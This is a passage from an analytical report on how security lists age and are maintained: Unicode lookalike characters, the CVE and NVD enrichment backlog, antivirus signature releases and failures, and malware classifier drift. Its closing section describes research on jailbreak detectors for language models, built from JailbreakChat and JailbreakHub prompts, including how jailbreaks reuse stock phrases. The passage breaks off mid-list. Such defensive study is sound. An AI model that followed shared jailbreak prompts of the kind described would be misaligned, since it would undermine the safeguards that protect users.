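The scan also can't test characters missing from its fonts, such as the one for which Pournader had no font. It tests only single characters, but an attacker can also use two letters that look like one, such as *rn* for *m*. paultendo's *"oy" is ѹ* describes a program that compared the outlines of all 676 pairs of lowercase Latin letters with about 133,000 characters, using 245 fonts, and found 571,753 matches. According to the post, no standard covers these systematically. The file's format could accommodate them, because a prototype can contain several characters, but somebody would have to decide which matches are worth including.

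The standard concentrates on characters it allows in identifiers, which is its defense against long lists of omissions. A site that follows its advice rejects all other characters, so a missing entry for one of them does no harm there. paultendo's own work largely supports this, since only 102 of the roughly 250,000 pairs found in another scan mattered for domain names. The same policy limits the damage from new characters. Of the 13,007 that version 18 added, 11,328 belong to Seal, an ancient Chinese script, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) places the release's new scripts among those excluded from identifiers by default. The policy doesn't protect sites that accept any character.

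### Whose letters the list covers

The standard allows both characters in each of Corbett's suggested pairs, so the policy doesn't explain why the suggestions took so long. Hardly any of them involve the Latin alphabet. Ten of the 23 entries are for Thaana, the script of the Maldives, five are for Khmer, and others are for Sinhala, Thai, Lao, Tibetan and Burmese. Davis and Suignard themselves write that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention, and they note that the file has many mappings between Latin and Cyrillic.

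Some of this bias is reasonable. Many of the most valuable names to imitate are in Latin letters, and a fake "paypal" can reach victims in any country. But a list that covers Cyrillic thoroughly does little to protect a Khmer speaker whose bank has a Khmer name. The scans partly have the same bias, since the larger of the two image searches looked only for imitations of Latin characters.

Scripts outside the recommended set get even less attention. Indonesia's domain registry, PANDI, asked the Consortium to move the Balinese and Buginese scripts into a more favourable category. The working group declined both requests in January 2026, for lack of evidence that people commonly use the scripts online. PANDI had suggested that the Buginese script's low classification holds back its adoption, and the group replied that a script must be in everyday use before it can be recommended for security-sensitive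 names. This is a sensible way to protect most users, but the lookalikes in a script may go largely unexamined until many people depend on that script.

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, has dealt with this one script or language at a time. An earlier list of omissions from the Unicode file drew on ICANN's expert panels. ICANN's rules for top-level domains treat certain characters as variants of one another. Once somebody registers a name, nobody else can register one that differs only by a variant. The format for these rules can also express resemblances that the confusables file can't. For example, the Tamil word *shri* has two spellings that begin with different letters, ஶ and ஸ. The letters are normally easy to tell apart, but the two spellings look identical on some very common systems. The confusables file maps only single characters, so it could catch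 this only by treating the two letters as lookalikes in every Tamil word. ICANN's format allows whole sequences as variants, so a panel can list the two spellings without making the letters themselves variants.

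## How reports become entries: CVE and the US vulnerability database

David Corbett's 23 lookalike entries took more than six years to appear in a published version of the Unicode file. The CVE List, by contrast, gained a record about every two and a half minutes in November 2026. It can grow this fast because hundreds of organisations write the records. At the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), one contractor's team adds the details that many security tools need. The NVD fell behind in 2024 and has not caught up.

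### From discovery to a scanner

In a fairly typical case, an outside researcher found a flaw in Revive Adserver that let someone register a username that looked identical to another, and the reporting platform HackerOne gave the flaw a CVE number. Organisations that can assign these numbers are called CVE Numbering Authorities, and the authority is often the vendor of the faulty product. Researchers and vendors can also coordinate a disclosure through a government system. CISA launched a new version of that system in September 2026, with clearer reporting forms and more automation (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

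The numbering authority decides whether the report describes a vulnerability that belongs on the list, and whether it needs one number or several. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the authority can reserve a number while details are missing. It rejects the number if the report doesn't qualify or the reporter withdraws it. If the vendor denies that the vulnerability is real, the record may get a "disputed" tag, sometimes long after people have started to use the record.

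A reserved number can circulate before anyone publishes the record. RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup*, a site that combines several vulnerability databases, tracks mentions of these "ghost CVEs" in advisories and on social media. For six days after Revive published its advisory, the flaw had no published CVE record, so a program that relied on the CVE List could not find it.

Once the NVD has copied the record, an analyst may enrich it, which takes five steps:

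1. Read and label the linked material, and search the web for more.
2. Choose a weakness category from a shortened version of MITRE's catalogue.
3. Assign a severity score, if nobody has supplied one.
4. Write an applicability statement, which lists the affected products and versions in a format that programs can read.
5. Have a second experienced analyst check the result.

The fourth step connects the record to a scanner. Suppose the statement covers every version of a product before 6.2, and a company's inventory lists version 6.1. The scanner compares the two and raises an alarm. Without the statement, the record may still explain the problem in English, but a scanner that relies on the NVD has no product name to match, so the company gets a false negative.

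| Stage | Who does it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Report and numbering | The finder and a numbering authority | Varies from case to case |
| Publication of the record | The numbering authority | Six days after the advisory, for Revive |
| Copy to the NVD | Automatic | Usually under an hour |
| Enrichment | NIST's contractors | A target of one business day for exploited flaws, and no date for many others |
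| Match | The user's scanner | Depends on how often it updates |

### Why numbering kept up and enrichment did not

The number of numbering authorities passed 400 in 2024 and 460 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). Each new authority brings its own staff, so a flood of reports about one company's products need not delay anybody else's. A vendor has to investigate a flaw anyway to fix it, so writing the record adds fairly little work.

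Enrichment had no such spare capacity. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when a contract lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST hired a new contractor in May, but the team was not fully trained until November. Meanwhile, NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. It had not processed more than 5,000 in any month, and the evaluators estimated that even a fully trained team doing nothing else could have processed only about 5,300 a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

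The lapsed contract started the backlog, but the backlog kept growing after the new team was trained. Severity scores and applicability statements took up about 80% of the processing time, and the statements took most of it. The statements use product names from a dictionary that only NIST maintains. Vendors could number their own flaws and knew which of their versions were vulnerable, but even large vendors struggled with the format, and analysts had to redo their statements. Adding a product to the dictionary required an email, which an analyst processed by hand. NIST is building a console that would let vendors add product names directly.

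CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024 to help. It stopped writing applicability statements that December, partly because they took so long. The Office of Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases between May 2024 and the end of 2025 in which both agencies had done the same task on the same vulnerability. Both programmes used the same contractor. Until March 2025, NIST would not use CISA's work because its system would have credited that work to NIST's own analysts. That concern was reasonable, but it didn't justify letting the backlog grow.

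Spreading the work among hundreds of organisations also causes problems, because they don't all number the same things. The Linux project became a numbering authority in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI notes, began numbering thousands of bug fixes that it had carried back to older versions. Many authorities also leave out the product name that a scanner needs, so delegating the records did not solve the problem that had slowed NIST down. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on a naming standard, complains that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable identifier.

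### What NIST decided in April 2026

Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST's analysts enriched 45% more records in 2025 than in any previous year, but NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record.

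Under the new policy, NIST prioritizes a record if it meets at least one of three conditions. The first is that CISA has added the vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. NIST aims to enrich these records within one business day of that addition, a target it did not have before. The Office of Inspector General applied a one-weekday standard to 226 vulnerabilities that CISA added between February 2024 and December 2025, and found that NIST had been late for 34% of them.

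A record also qualifies if the US federal government uses the software, or if the software is "critical" under a 2021 executive order. The critical categories include operating systems, web browsers, network security products and backup tools, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs*. NIST still lists all other records but marks them "Not Scheduled".

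NIST then applied the same label, "Not Scheduled", to every unenriched record in the backlog that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026, although it may return to some of them if it has time. None of these were in the exploited catalogue, because NIST had always given records in that catalogue priority. The Revive record dates from December 2025, so it would have received the label too if nobody had enriched it by April.

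NIST also cut the work it does on each record. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, and it reanalyses a changed record only if it knows that the change materially affects the data NIST added. Users can email NIST to request an exception to any of these rules.

Dropping the second score is the easiest part to defend. To produce a score, an analyst answers a set of questions, such as how complex the attack is and what privileges it requires, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. Three specialists at the Office of Inspector General tried this on a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two of them scoring each one. They gave identical answers for only 8 of the 69 vulnerabilities they managed to analyse (12%). Their scores probably differed less than this suggests, since two people can disagree on one question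 and still arrive at similar scores. NIST also pointed out that its own analysts have months of training and double-check every score. But by August 2025 nearly 80% of numbering authorities were supplying scores and CISA filled in the rest, so a second score seems less useful than a product list that nobody else is writing.

NIST objected that a vendor might understate the severity of its own flaws. The worry is reasonable, but NIST gave the evaluators no evidence that this was happening. NIST's lawyers added that federal law requires it to assign severity metrics to vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The evaluators replied that the law doesn't require NIST to calculate a score.

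### A long list and a short one

The CVE List favours coverage over precision, while CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities does the reverse. Epoch AI counts about 284,000 CVE records published since the start of 2020, nearly two-fifths of them in 2026. CISA adds a vulnerability to its catalogue only after confirming that attackers are using it. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports, for example, that CISA added four on 20 November 2026 and that federal agencies had until 23 November to deal with them.

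A security team that treated every new CVE record as a warning of an attack would rarely miss a publicly known vulnerability, but nearly all its warnings would be false alarms. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026). Epoch AI counts 56,911 new records in those months, or about 400 for every exploited vulnerability.

Severity scores are of limited help in deciding which vulnerabilities to fix. Of those records, 29,265 had a rating of high or critical. Even if these included all 141 exploited vulnerabilities, a team that fixed only high and critical ones would fix more than 200 for each one that attackers used. It would also miss some exploited vulnerabilities. One of CISA's four additions in November, a flaw in an SAP product, scored 6.5, which counts as medium. In September, CISA (2026) ended its weekly summary of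 new vulnerabilities, which it had based on severity scores. It now tells federal agencies to consider evidence of exploitation and how exposed a system is.

Nobody knows what share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit. Google's researchers counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities for 2025, or about 0.3% of the total, while VulnCheck counted 422, or about 1%. The companies may define exploitation differently, and each can count only what somebody noticed. RadioCSIRT links to six catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities, including CISA's and its own, so even a short list can miss vulnerabilities that another includes.

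The short list also comes too late for the first victims, because CISA needs evidence of an attack before it adds an entry. In early 2026 an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Google's researchers saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) quotes an estimate from the security company Recorded Future that the average time to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. If that is right, the product list would often arrive after the first attacks even if NIST always met its one-day target.

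A team that starts its patching with the exploited catalogue therefore shouldn't leave an internet-facing system unpatched until the flaw appears there.

### Flaws found with AI

The CVE List grew by 109,348 records between 1 January and 5 December 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. That exceeded the forecasts. An engineer at Cisco had expected about 70,000 for the year. By September the forecast was 96,000 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*), and by 18 November the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

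Much of this is very likely due to AI. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave trusted partners access. OpenAI started a similar programme in May. The monthly count tripled between April and November. The timing alone is weak evidence, but software companies also found far more flaws in their own products over the same period. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, compared with 309 a year earlier. One update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, compared with 11 in an equivalent update the year before. Chrome's director of engineering attributed the increase to better AI models and Google's investment in using them.

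Google's own staff reported 401 of those 433 flaws. This helps explain how numbering kept up with the surge, because a company that finds, fixes and numbers its own flaws doesn't have to wait for anyone else. The number of records also overstates the work for users, who can deal with all 433 by installing one update. The NVD's analysts have much more work, because they more or less have to look up each record separately.

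AI may also have made each record slower to enrich. Booth said discovery tools based on language models were largely responsible for growth in the number of product identifiers. New identifiers take more time because analysts spend longest on products that aren't yet in the dictionary.

The effect on quality is harder to judge. The AI-written reports that curl receives have improved. But when several people report the same flaw, a numbering authority has to sort out the duplicates before it publishes, or the flaw may get two numbers. In its September 2026 plan for improving CVE, CISA warned that faster discovery would expose weaknesses in the process, especially when the quality of submissions is uneven. VulnCheck's Caitlin Condon told Starks that CISA could already calculate many of the quality measures it proposed, but doesn't publish them. Until it does, outsiders can't easily tell whether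 the average record has become better or worse.

The share of listed flaws that attackers exploit has hardly changed during the surge in discoveries. In July, Bloomberg's reporting in Claims Journal supported the idea that AI would fill the list with flaws no attacker cares about, since CISA's catalogue showed no rise in exploitation. By the end of August, however, Google's count of exploited flaws for 2026 had already passed its total for 2025. As a share of Epoch AI's totals, exploited flaws made up 0.27% in 2025 and 0.25% in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers have had less time to use the newest flaws.

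A steady share could also hide two opposite trends. Defenders may be finding more flaws that attackers would have ignored, while attackers exploit the useful ones more quickly. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers rapidly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, and they think AI may be helping attackers study patches and advisories.

### Triage and the software it leaves out

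At its 2025 pace of about 42,000 records a year, NIST would need about two years and seven months to enrich the records published so far in 2026, and attackers will probably never use most of the vulnerabilities they describe. NIST had to choose which records to enrich. Before April it was already leaving thousands untouched, without telling users which ones it would get to. An explicit rule at least lets users plan around the gaps.

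The rule reflects the needs of the US government more than those of all the database's users, who numbered about 300,000 in a single month, according to NIST. A hospital in Portugal may depend on software that no US agency runs. Open-source software is a particular worry. It counts as critical if it belongs to one of the listed categories, such as web browsers, but the libraries that programmers build into other products qualify only "in specific cases", when software in those categories needs them to work. A library inside the hospital's appointment system might not qualify. It would if a federal agency also used it, but NIST's analysts may not know what is inside every product that agencies buy.

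Machine-readable names are also most helpful for libraries, because the people running a product often don't know which libraries it contains. Brian Fox of Sonatype, a company that helps developers manage open-source components, told Starks that incomplete records create work for everyone who has to check whether a flaw affects them. If NIST skips a library that a thousand companies use, each may have to do the research NIST would have done once. Avoiding this duplicated work is the strongest argument for central enrichment, and it applies even if attackers exploit few of the flaws.

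Users can ask NIST to enrich a record, but they first have to suspect that it matters. A company with a security team might do this, but a volunteer project or a small clinic probably won't. Help Net Security noted when the policy began that nobody yet knew how quickly NIST would respond to requests.

Even with triage, NIST may not keep up with the software it prioritises. If more than about 29% of the 17,223 records from November 2026 met its conditions, NIST would have over 5,000 to process, more than it processed in any month up to the end of 2025. Dropping the duplicate scores saves some time, but NIST still has to do the slowest step.

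NIST hopes AI can speed up enrichment. Its staff presented early results from an AI agent for this work in September, according to NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database* describes how NIST also asked the public which tasks it could automate and which should stay under human review. Scoring may be a poor candidate, since the Office of Inspector General tried an AI model on it and found about as much inconsistency as among its specialists. Applicability statements look more promising, because an analyst can check a product name and version number against the vendor's advisory. It would be simpler still if vendors supplied the names themselves in a format NIST accepts. Large companies could manage this, but volunteers who maintain open-source libraries would have more work to do for each flaw that AI finds.

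## How updates are shipped and old entries removed: antivirus signatures

When a scanner matches an NVD record to a product, somebody still has to decide whether to patch. Antivirus software usually automatically blocks or removes any file that matches a signature. Vendors have to release signatures quickly to keep malware out, but a wrong signature can disable thousands of computers before the vendor notices. Antivirus companies have had to balance these risks for decades, and two of their worst mistakes show which checks a fast release needs.

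### Five ways to recognise a trojan

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) describes Boxer, an Android trojan that poses as an installer and secretly sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. The table shows several ways a vendor could recognise it, using made-up signatures listed roughly in order of generality.

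| Signature | What it matches | Versions of Boxer it adds | Harmless app it might flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | One exact file | None | Almost none, unless an analyst mislabelled the file |
| Byte pattern | Any file containing Boxer's premium number | Copies with a new name or icon | A call blocker that lists scam numbers |
| YARA rule | An "installer" that can send texts and contains any of several premium numbers | Copies that switch to another listed number | A real installer that takes payment by text |
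| Behavioural rule | Any app that texts a premium number unprompted | Rewritten or disguised copies | A parking app that renews tickets automatically |
| Cloud lookup | Whatever the vendor's server currently flags | Copies found since the last download | New software that few people have installed |

A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's whole contents, so changing a single byte defeats it. YARA is a language for rules that combine several features. A rule's writer can narrow it by requiring more features or broaden it by allowing alternatives, so a careful YARA rule may raise fewer false alarms than a short byte pattern. Hashes, byte patterns and most YARA rules examine a file without running it, and malware authors often evade them by compressing or encrypting the code. Behavioural rules still work on such malware, but only after it has started to run.

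With cloud lookup, the antivirus program sends a hash or description of a file to the vendor's server, which checks it against the latest data. A new entry then protects every connected customer without a download. The server can also use information that no single computer has, such as how many other customers have the file.

Errors reach customers just as quickly. Ullrich, of the training organisation SANS, published an account from a McAfee customer whose antivirus software had started deleting harmless files, including a Cisco phone program. The fault was in McAfee's lookup servers, which the company shut down while it fixed the problem.

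### From a sample to an update

A signature starts with a sample of the malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports that large security companies collect samples from their customers' computers and exchange them under sharing agreements. Researchers have also pooled reports in the WildList, a registry of viruses seen spreading among users. Another source is VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products.

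Even 70 products together miss some malware at first. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no product on VirusTotal flagged initially, but that at least five unrelated products flagged on a rescan 30 or more days later. The dataset doesn't show how common such files are, because the researchers collected as many as they could find but capped the number of ordinary malicious files.

Vendors receive too many samples to write every signature by hand. Software can group similar files, find byte sequences they share, and discard any that also occur in harmless programs. This works best for large families. In the *EMBER2024* data, 12 of the 6,787 families account for 34% of the malicious files, so a few good signatures could cover many of them. Another 3,124 families have five files or fewer, which gives the software little to compare.

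The vendor then runs the new signatures on a collection of clean files, such as Windows components and popular applications. Any match is a false positive, and the vendor corrects the signature before release. The collection will never include everything customers use, especially programs that companies write for themselves.

How often an update is released depends on what it can break. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint's Safe Deployment Practices* (Weber, 2024) describes monthly updates to the program itself and detection updates that may come several times a day. The detection updates never change the parts that run in the kernel, the core of Windows, so a mistake in one is less likely to crash the computer. They go first to Microsoft's own devices, then to customers who have volunteered for early access, and then gradually to everyone else. Microsoft monitors reports from these devices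 (telemetry) and can correct a problem through the cloud in minutes. Customers can also return to an earlier version.

ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, splits its signatures between a large main file and a smaller daily one. In *Bug #14108*, a user of the firewall software pfSense reported that the main file was outdated because it dated from September 2021, but it was the latest version. It held 6,647,427 signatures, and newer signatures were in the daily file. The age of a single file can therefore be misleading about how current a registry is.

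Malware counts need similar care. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 33 million blocked attacks on Android users in 2024, but one malicious app can account for thousands of attacks. Joyce and colleagues put VirusShare, the largest public malware collection they know of, at about 41.7 million files. Many of those files may be minor variants that one signature could match.

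### McAfee's faulty update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010 McAfee released a signature for the W32/Wecorl.a virus, which attacks Windows system files. The signature also matched the genuine svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run many of its background services. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that the antivirus program quarantined the file on computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, which made some of them shut down. Others lost their network connection or kept restarting.

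McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), written after a question session with a McAfee engineer, reports that another engineer had altered the test setup to match a government customer's, and nobody had changed it back. The tests therefore missed the problem on a version of Windows that many customers used.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, McAfee said the false positive had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, but refused to say how many computers that meant. Some people guessed as many as 300,000, or half a percent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed. An outside executive expected each repair to take about 30 minutes of manual work. At that rate, repairing 300,000 computers would take 150,000 hours, or roughly 75 years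 for one full-time employee.

Recovery was slow partly because McAfee's distribution system was designed to spread updates and had no good way to stop them. Copies of the bad file sat on many servers, so McAfee could not withdraw it from one place. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* adds that the tool that companies used to manage McAfee software had probably spread the file faster. The tool could not undo the damage, because the broken computers were no longer on the network.

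Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* reports that McAfee promised extra tests for any signature that affects critical system files, and an online list of such files that its software should never remove. McAfee also planned automatic controls on changes to the test environment and three rounds of testing, the last on its own office computers. These changes were sensible, but McAfee had needed them earlier. A previous update had flagged many ordinary programs as a virus called W95/CTX, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up*.

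### CrowdStrike's crash of July 2024

CrowdStrike, which sells security software to companies, delivers new behavioural rules as data files, separately from the program that reads them. In February 2024 it added a type of rule for spotting attacks that misuse named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

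1. The definition of the new rule type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. The first rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required something specific in that field.
4. The program tried to read a 21st value, reached memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

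CrowdStrike had an automatic validator for new rules, but the validator also assumed there were 21 values. The company had tested the rule type with twelve automated cases, all of which accepted anything in the last field. It had then released four rules without trouble in March and April, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those releases among the company's reasons for trusting the July release.

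CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. In that time it affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but CrowdStrike's customers included airlines and hospitals. Fortune (2024) reports an estimated cost of more than $5 billion to Fortune 500 companies, and Delta Air Lines put its losses above $500 million. It took ten days to bring about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online.

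The rule crashed the program that was reading it rather than mistaking a harmless file for malware, so a collection of clean files would not have revealed this fault. Installing the update on an ordinary computer before release would probably have caught both this error and McAfee's.

CrowdStrike already released program updates in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did neither for rules, presumably because they were urgent and the company thought of them as data. After the crash, it fixed the mismatch, made the program check the length of the list, and required tests with a specific value in every field. It also began releasing rules to gradually larger groups of computers, according to a CrowdStrike executive's congressional testimony, reported by SecurityWeek. By July 2025, the software could detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode, and customers could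 schedule rule updates or stay on a particular version, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025).

### How much a slower release costs

After the McAfee failure, some customers asked for a feature that would hold each update on test machines for perhaps four hours before passing it to everyone else. As a rough estimate from the model used earlier, a four-hour delay would reduce coverage by about 0.1% if half of all attacks changed every three months, and by about 11% if half changed every day. A delay does the most harm in a sudden outbreak, since malware that doubled its victims every hour would have sixteen times as many after four hours.

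For most signatures, staging the release over a few hours seems well worth the delay. If CrowdStrike had sent its rule to 1% of the affected devices first and waited for the results, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Vendors can still make exceptions for outbreaks, but according to an older eWeek column, they are most tempted to skip tests in an emergency.

404 Tech Support raises a good objection to customers delaying updates on their own by asking what happens if everybody delays. The fault then appears a few hours later and affects just as many computers. Some computers have to get the update first, and they have to resemble the rest. If a fault affects one computer in 200, a random group of 1,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one affected machine. But a vendor's staff are not a random group. If none of them had used Windows XP, testing on their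 computers would not have caught McAfee's mistake.

Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). A shared requirement helps because a vendor that releases updates more slowly on its own may look worse than its rivals.

### Retiring old signatures

Antivirus programs normally keep their signatures in memory so they can quickly compare each file with all of them. Every signature takes up space, and many also make the program slower to load or to scan files. The vendor also has to pay for the downloads, which is a particular burden for ClamAV because it has no subscription income.

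ClamAV's signature set had "grown without bound" since 2002, according to its November 2025 clean-up announcement (ClamAV (2025)). By then some servers no longer had enough resources to run it. Cisco's security researchers decided what to remove by checking which signatures had matched anything in their own and their partners' data "over an extended period of time". They did not say how long that period was or how many matches a signature needed to stay.

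ClamAV confirmed on 18 December that the main file had shrunk from 163 to 85 megabytes and the daily file from 62 to 22. Their combined size fell by about half, and the team expected memory use to fall by as much as a quarter. If a million computers each downloaded both files once, traffic would fall by about 118 terabytes.

A lack of matches is decent evidence that a signature is no longer useful, but Cisco and its partners cannot see every attack. A signature might matter only to a mail server in a country where none of them has many customers. Attackers can also easily find out which old malware is worth reusing, because anyone can download the new version of ClamAV and scan samples to see which get through.

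ClamAV has promised to restore signatures if old threats return, though that would be too late for the first victims. *ClamAV Signature Retirement Announcement* (Bell, 2025) says the team intends to keep retired signatures in a separate database. This is a good compromise, since a cautious user with plenty of memory could load the old signatures too. A vendor with a cloud service could instead keep them on its servers, where they would take up no memory on customers' computers.

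### How malware classifiers age

Many antivirus products also use classifiers, which are trained on examples of malware and harmless software to tell the two apart. A classifier may detect a new variant that matches no signature, but it too becomes less accurate as malware changes. Researchers have often missed this decline because they mixed old and new samples in their tests.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) raised the problem with three Android malware classifiers and 129,000 apps. An extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious. It measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if few of the apps a classifier flags are harmless and it misses few malicious ones. Drebin, a well-known classifier, scored 0.85 when the apps were divided at random between training and testing,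 but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years. A neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

The random split is misleading because malware comes in families. If one member of a 2018 family ends up in the training data, the classifier can easily recognise its relatives in the test. A real classifier in 2014 could not have seen any of them. Kan and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

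- All training samples must be older than all test samples.
- The harmless and malicious samples must come from the same period, or the classifier may learn to recognise the age of an app.
- The test must contain a realistic share of malware.

The third rule matters because precision depends on how common attacks are. The same Drebin classifier, tested on the later years, would score 0.53 instead of 0.47 if 90% of the test apps were malicious, even though it would be no better at recognising malware.

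In a later and longer study, Haque and colleagues collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained a common type of classifier on the first two years. It missed 1.7% of malware from the same period, 50.5% from 2016–17 and 64.1% from 2018–25. The false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. If one app in ten were malicious, about 80% of the alarms would be real at the start and 75% in the final period, so a company that checked only its alarms would hardly notice that its classifier had begun to miss most malware.

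These figures also don't fit a constant rate of decay. A steady decline that left half of the malware detectable in 2016–17 would leave about 12% on average in 2018–25, but the classifier still caught 36%. Some malware apparently changes much more slowly than the rest, as in the earlier example that mixed durable and short-lived attacks. But the results varied widely from year to year, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

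Over shorter periods the decline can be small. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files in several formats, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. It did worse on evasive malware that antivirus products had initially missed. A similar classifier ranked a harmless file as more suspicious than a malicious one in about 0.3% of random pairs from the ordinary test, but in 4.6% of pairs that used the evasive malware. Many of the evasive files came from the same weeks as the training data, so their age can't be the main reason for the worse results.

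All these error rates are probably too low, because both teams used antivirus products to decide which files were malicious. Malware that every product kept missing would count as harmless.

Two papers suggest that AI agents may stay accurate longer than conventional classifiers. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system that needed no training on labelled malware samples, and its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on Android apps from 2017 to 2021. A conventional classifier trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) reports a similar advantage. But the language models behind these agents are probably newer than the apps in the tests, and may have learned from published reports about the same malware. This would break the first of Kan and colleagues' rules, even though nobody deliberately trained the agents on the test samples. A better test would use malware that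 appeared after the language model's training ended.

The more common remedy is retraining. Berruz Chungata and colleagues studied when it is necessary, using 23,190 Android samples from five malware families. One of their methods learns the range of a batch of 50 samples and measures what proportion of the next batch falls outside it. If that proportion changes enough, the system retrains the classifier. This was about as accurate as retraining after every batch and required far fewer new models.

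The experiment was easier than real detection because the classifiers only had to tell one malware family from another, and the researchers chose the settings that worked best on the test data. A maintainer could still use such a method to notice change before anyone has labelled the new samples, but retraining requires the labels. Alternatively, the classifier can withhold a verdict when its confidence is low, an approach that *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) traces through several earlier systems. Somebody then has to examine those files, and there will be more of them as the classifier gets older.

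## How jailbreak detectors decay and what retraining restores

Piet and colleagues found that a jailbreak detector could be retrained on its own labels and stay accurate for ten months, as long as new jailbreaks resembled the old ones. The detector needs real examples of any new kind of attack. Researchers have since tried to retrain detectors with very few such examples, sometimes only one.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

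To measure decay, Piet and colleagues needed to know which attacks people were using each day. AI companies have this information in their logs, but privacy restrictions keep them from sharing it. The researchers approximated it from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, which showed each prompt's votes on different dates. They dropped prompts that took several messages or had no slot for a harmful request, which left 76 exploits. Then they simulated ten attacks a day. Each simulated attacker was equally likely to be a novice, who favours prompts with many votes, or an experienced user, who favours prompts gaining votes quickly. This produced 3,000 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks.

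The other 900 or so came from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and similar sites. Its labels were unsuitable for training a detector, because many of its "jailbreaks" were explicit role-play stories or worked for only one request. After a keyword search and a lot of reading, the researchers kept about 35% of the 2,674 distinct prompts. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, so that a detector couldn't do well by memorising the requests. They also ran the supposedly harmless prompts through a model, read the 1,200 that got toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks.

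The dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because each JailbreakChat exploit appears about 40 times on average. Part of the drift over the ten months is just one popular prompt replacing another.

### Training a detector on its own labels

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of prompts, set it to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

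If coverage kept falling at that rate, it would take about nine and a half years to halve. That is close to the half-life assumed earlier for lookalike letters, and far from the three months assumed for shared jailbreaks. New prompts did replace old ones, but the detector could still detect them, probably because people who wrote new jailbreaks reused old phrases. Searching JailbreakHub for a few stock phrases found 223 of its usable jailbreaks.

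A service with many users would still want to avoid missing one jailbreak in eighteen. The researchers' remedy was self-training, which works as follows:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels all of the next week's prompts.
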